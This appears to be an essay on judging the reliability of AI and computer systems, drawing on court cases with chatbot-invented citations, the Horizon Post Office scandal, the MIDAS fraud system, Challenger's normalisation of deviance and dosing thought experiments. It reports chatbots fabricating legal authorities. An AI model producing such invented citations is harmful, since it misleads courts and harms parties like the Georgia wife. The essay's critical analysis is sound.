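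The AI in this trial is unreliable in the sense that no hospital would act on its output alone, but it still did some good without requiring anyone to tolerate a worse service. It worked because radiologists continued to read every image, and because the researchers measured the harm as well as the benefit and compared it with the care the women would otherwise have had.

### Invented citations in court

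No comparable figures exist for most uses of chatbots, but there are many case reports, and some of the best documented come from courts. When chatbots draft legal arguments, they sometimes cite cases that don't exist, with plausible names, courts and dates. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on such material. It had passed 700 cases by the end of 2025, and during that year the rate of new cases rose from a few a month to a few a day. If it has grown by three a day since then, the total is now around 1,700.

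Judges first responded to AI-invented citations with fines. In 2023, in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were made up. Some judges have concluded that fines are not enough. One in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, and the High Court in London warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation. In one of the two cases before the High Court, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI.

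A court case invented by an AI system should be among the easiest errors to catch. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, lawyers have a professional duty to do it, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do it too. Judges still encounter invented cases, which is a bad sign for fields where checking is harder and nobody is trying to prove the user wrong.

Sometimes the opponent and the judge also miss the error. In a Georgia divorce, a judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited two non-existent cases. The wife had to appeal, and the appeals court set the order aside in 2025. She hadn't used a chatbot, and the error affected her regardless of whether she trusted AI or had agreed to its use.

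Still, 1,700 cases are very few compared with the tens of millions that American courts alone receive each year. The database misses errors that no one noticed, and it can't show what share of AI-drafted documents contain invented cases, because nobody counts the documents that don't. It may be growing because more people use chatbots, or because judges have learned to look for invented cases, rather than because chatbots are getting worse at citing cases. Many of the people in the database had no lawyer, and some may have argued their case better with a chatbot than they would have alone.

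### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts treat a chatbot's citations as something to check, but they have sometimes accepted other computer output without checking it. The British Post Office's Horizon system, run by the technology company Fujitsu, was accounting software with no AI in it. From 1999 it recorded the money taken at thousands of local branches. When it wrongly showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Many sub-postmasters paid the difference out of their savings, and more than 900 were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting.

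Seema Misra was one of them. Horizon showed about £74,000 missing from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers asked for more of the system's data before the trial but did not get all of it. In 2010 a court sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. In 2019, after a group of sub-postmasters sued, a High Court judge established that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021 along with 38 others, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

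English law made these convictions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished the rule because it was burdensome in ordinary cases, where someone might have to confirm that each till or breathalyser worked. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but the company that runs the system usually holds the evidence she needs. In Horizon's case, that company and the Post Office both insisted that the system was sound.

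The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in early 2025, but it was still in force at the end of that year. The difficulty is writing a rule that would have protected Misra without requiring an expert witness for every parking ticket. One solution would be to make prosecutors prove reliability only for complex systems, and to give defendants a right to the error logs.

Horizon gives reason to doubt the third premise of the defence. The Post Office was one of the most trusted institutions in Britain, and concern for its reputation gave it a reason to deny the errors. Usage figures would not have helped either. Thousands of sub-postmasters used Horizon every day because their contracts required it, and most of them had no trouble on most days.

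The comparison with AI is limited because AI companies openly say that their systems make mistakes, while the Post Office denied for years that its own system did. But someone accused on the basis of a neural network's output would find it even harder than Misra did to show what had gone wrong, because reading the code would rarely reveal the error.

### What a collection of failures can show

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws on a public list of more than 800 incidents and controversies. It examines 283 cases from between 2012 and 2021 in which a system sold as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing, and sorts them by what had gone wrong. Some systems were built to do something impossible, such as judging people's character from their faces. Others had engineering faults, or worked at first but failed when conditions changed or someone attacked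 them. In the last group, the seller had exaggerated or misdescribed what the system could do. California's finding about the name Autopilot would belong in this group.

Raji and colleagues objected that policymakers and even critics of AI assume that it works, and then argue about whether it is fair or too powerful. They thought the first question should be whether a product works, because weighing the benefits and drawbacks of one that doesn't is pointless. The objection was useful in 2022, when many of the products on sale were crude prediction tools. It applies less well to today's leading systems, which work on many tasks, and it is harder to establish which tasks those are than whether the systems work at all.

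A Michigan state computer system called MIDAS wrongly flagged Brian Russell, a father of two, for unemployment benefit fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Russell had not chosen MIDAS, and he could have avoided it only by giving up benefits he was entitled to.

Unusually, MIDAS's error rate was also measured. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases in which the system had found fraud without any human involvement, and 93% of the findings were wrong. Russell's story alone would be consistent with a system that made one mistake in ten thousand cases.

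Case reports generally can't show how often AI fails. Raji and colleagues collected 283 cases, all of them failures because they left out everything else. Their collection is also skewed towards failures that journalists heard about, and a wrongful arrest makes the news more easily than a slightly wrong drug dose.

Case reports are good at showing, step by step, how a failure happens and who is harmed. Nobody could have learned from a crash rate that McGee was reaching for his phone, or from an accuracy score that Misra's lawyers couldn't get the data. A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Case reports often show that the person who was hurt was not the one who decided to rely on the system, which surveys of users would miss.

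### When nothing goes wrong

Most uses of an unreliable system end without visible harm. In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how misleading this can be. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping. Engineers found that gas had damaged the seals on several early flights, which the design did not allow for. But each shuttle came back safely, so the engineers and managers gradually came to see some damage as normal. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, the seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

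Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. The people involved had reviewed the damage after each flight, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the last. She did not think they were reckless or had broken the rules. The standard moved so slowly that nobody noticed how far it had gone. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI, arguing that companies give AI agents more access and less supervision because no attack has hurt them so far.

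A clean record can be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. Suppose that one in 500 of its dosing answers is harmful, and that 1,000 doctors each use 200 answers a year without checking them. About 670 of the doctors will receive no harmful answers that year and could truthfully report that they had no problems. The other 330 will each use at least one harmful answer in treating their patients.

Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. This record is better evidence than a doctor's memory of a good year because it is long, somebody counts every crash, and outsiders can compare the result with human drivers. The doctor's memory mostly reflects not having heard of any problems.

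Checking can make the problem worse if people forget that it was there. Suppose a hospital chatbot suggests 10,000 doses in a year and pharmacists check them all. No patient is harmed, so the manager concludes that the chatbot is safe and moves the pharmacists to other work. But if the chatbot was wrong 200 times and the pharmacists caught every error, the clean record depended on their checks, which the next year's patients won't have. The manager should have asked how many doses the pharmacists had corrected.

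Some organisations take steps to keep this information. Airport security officers rarely see a real weapon in a bag, so the software on many X-ray machines occasionally inserts a picture of one. The officer finds out at once whether she missed it, and her employer can see how many she catches.
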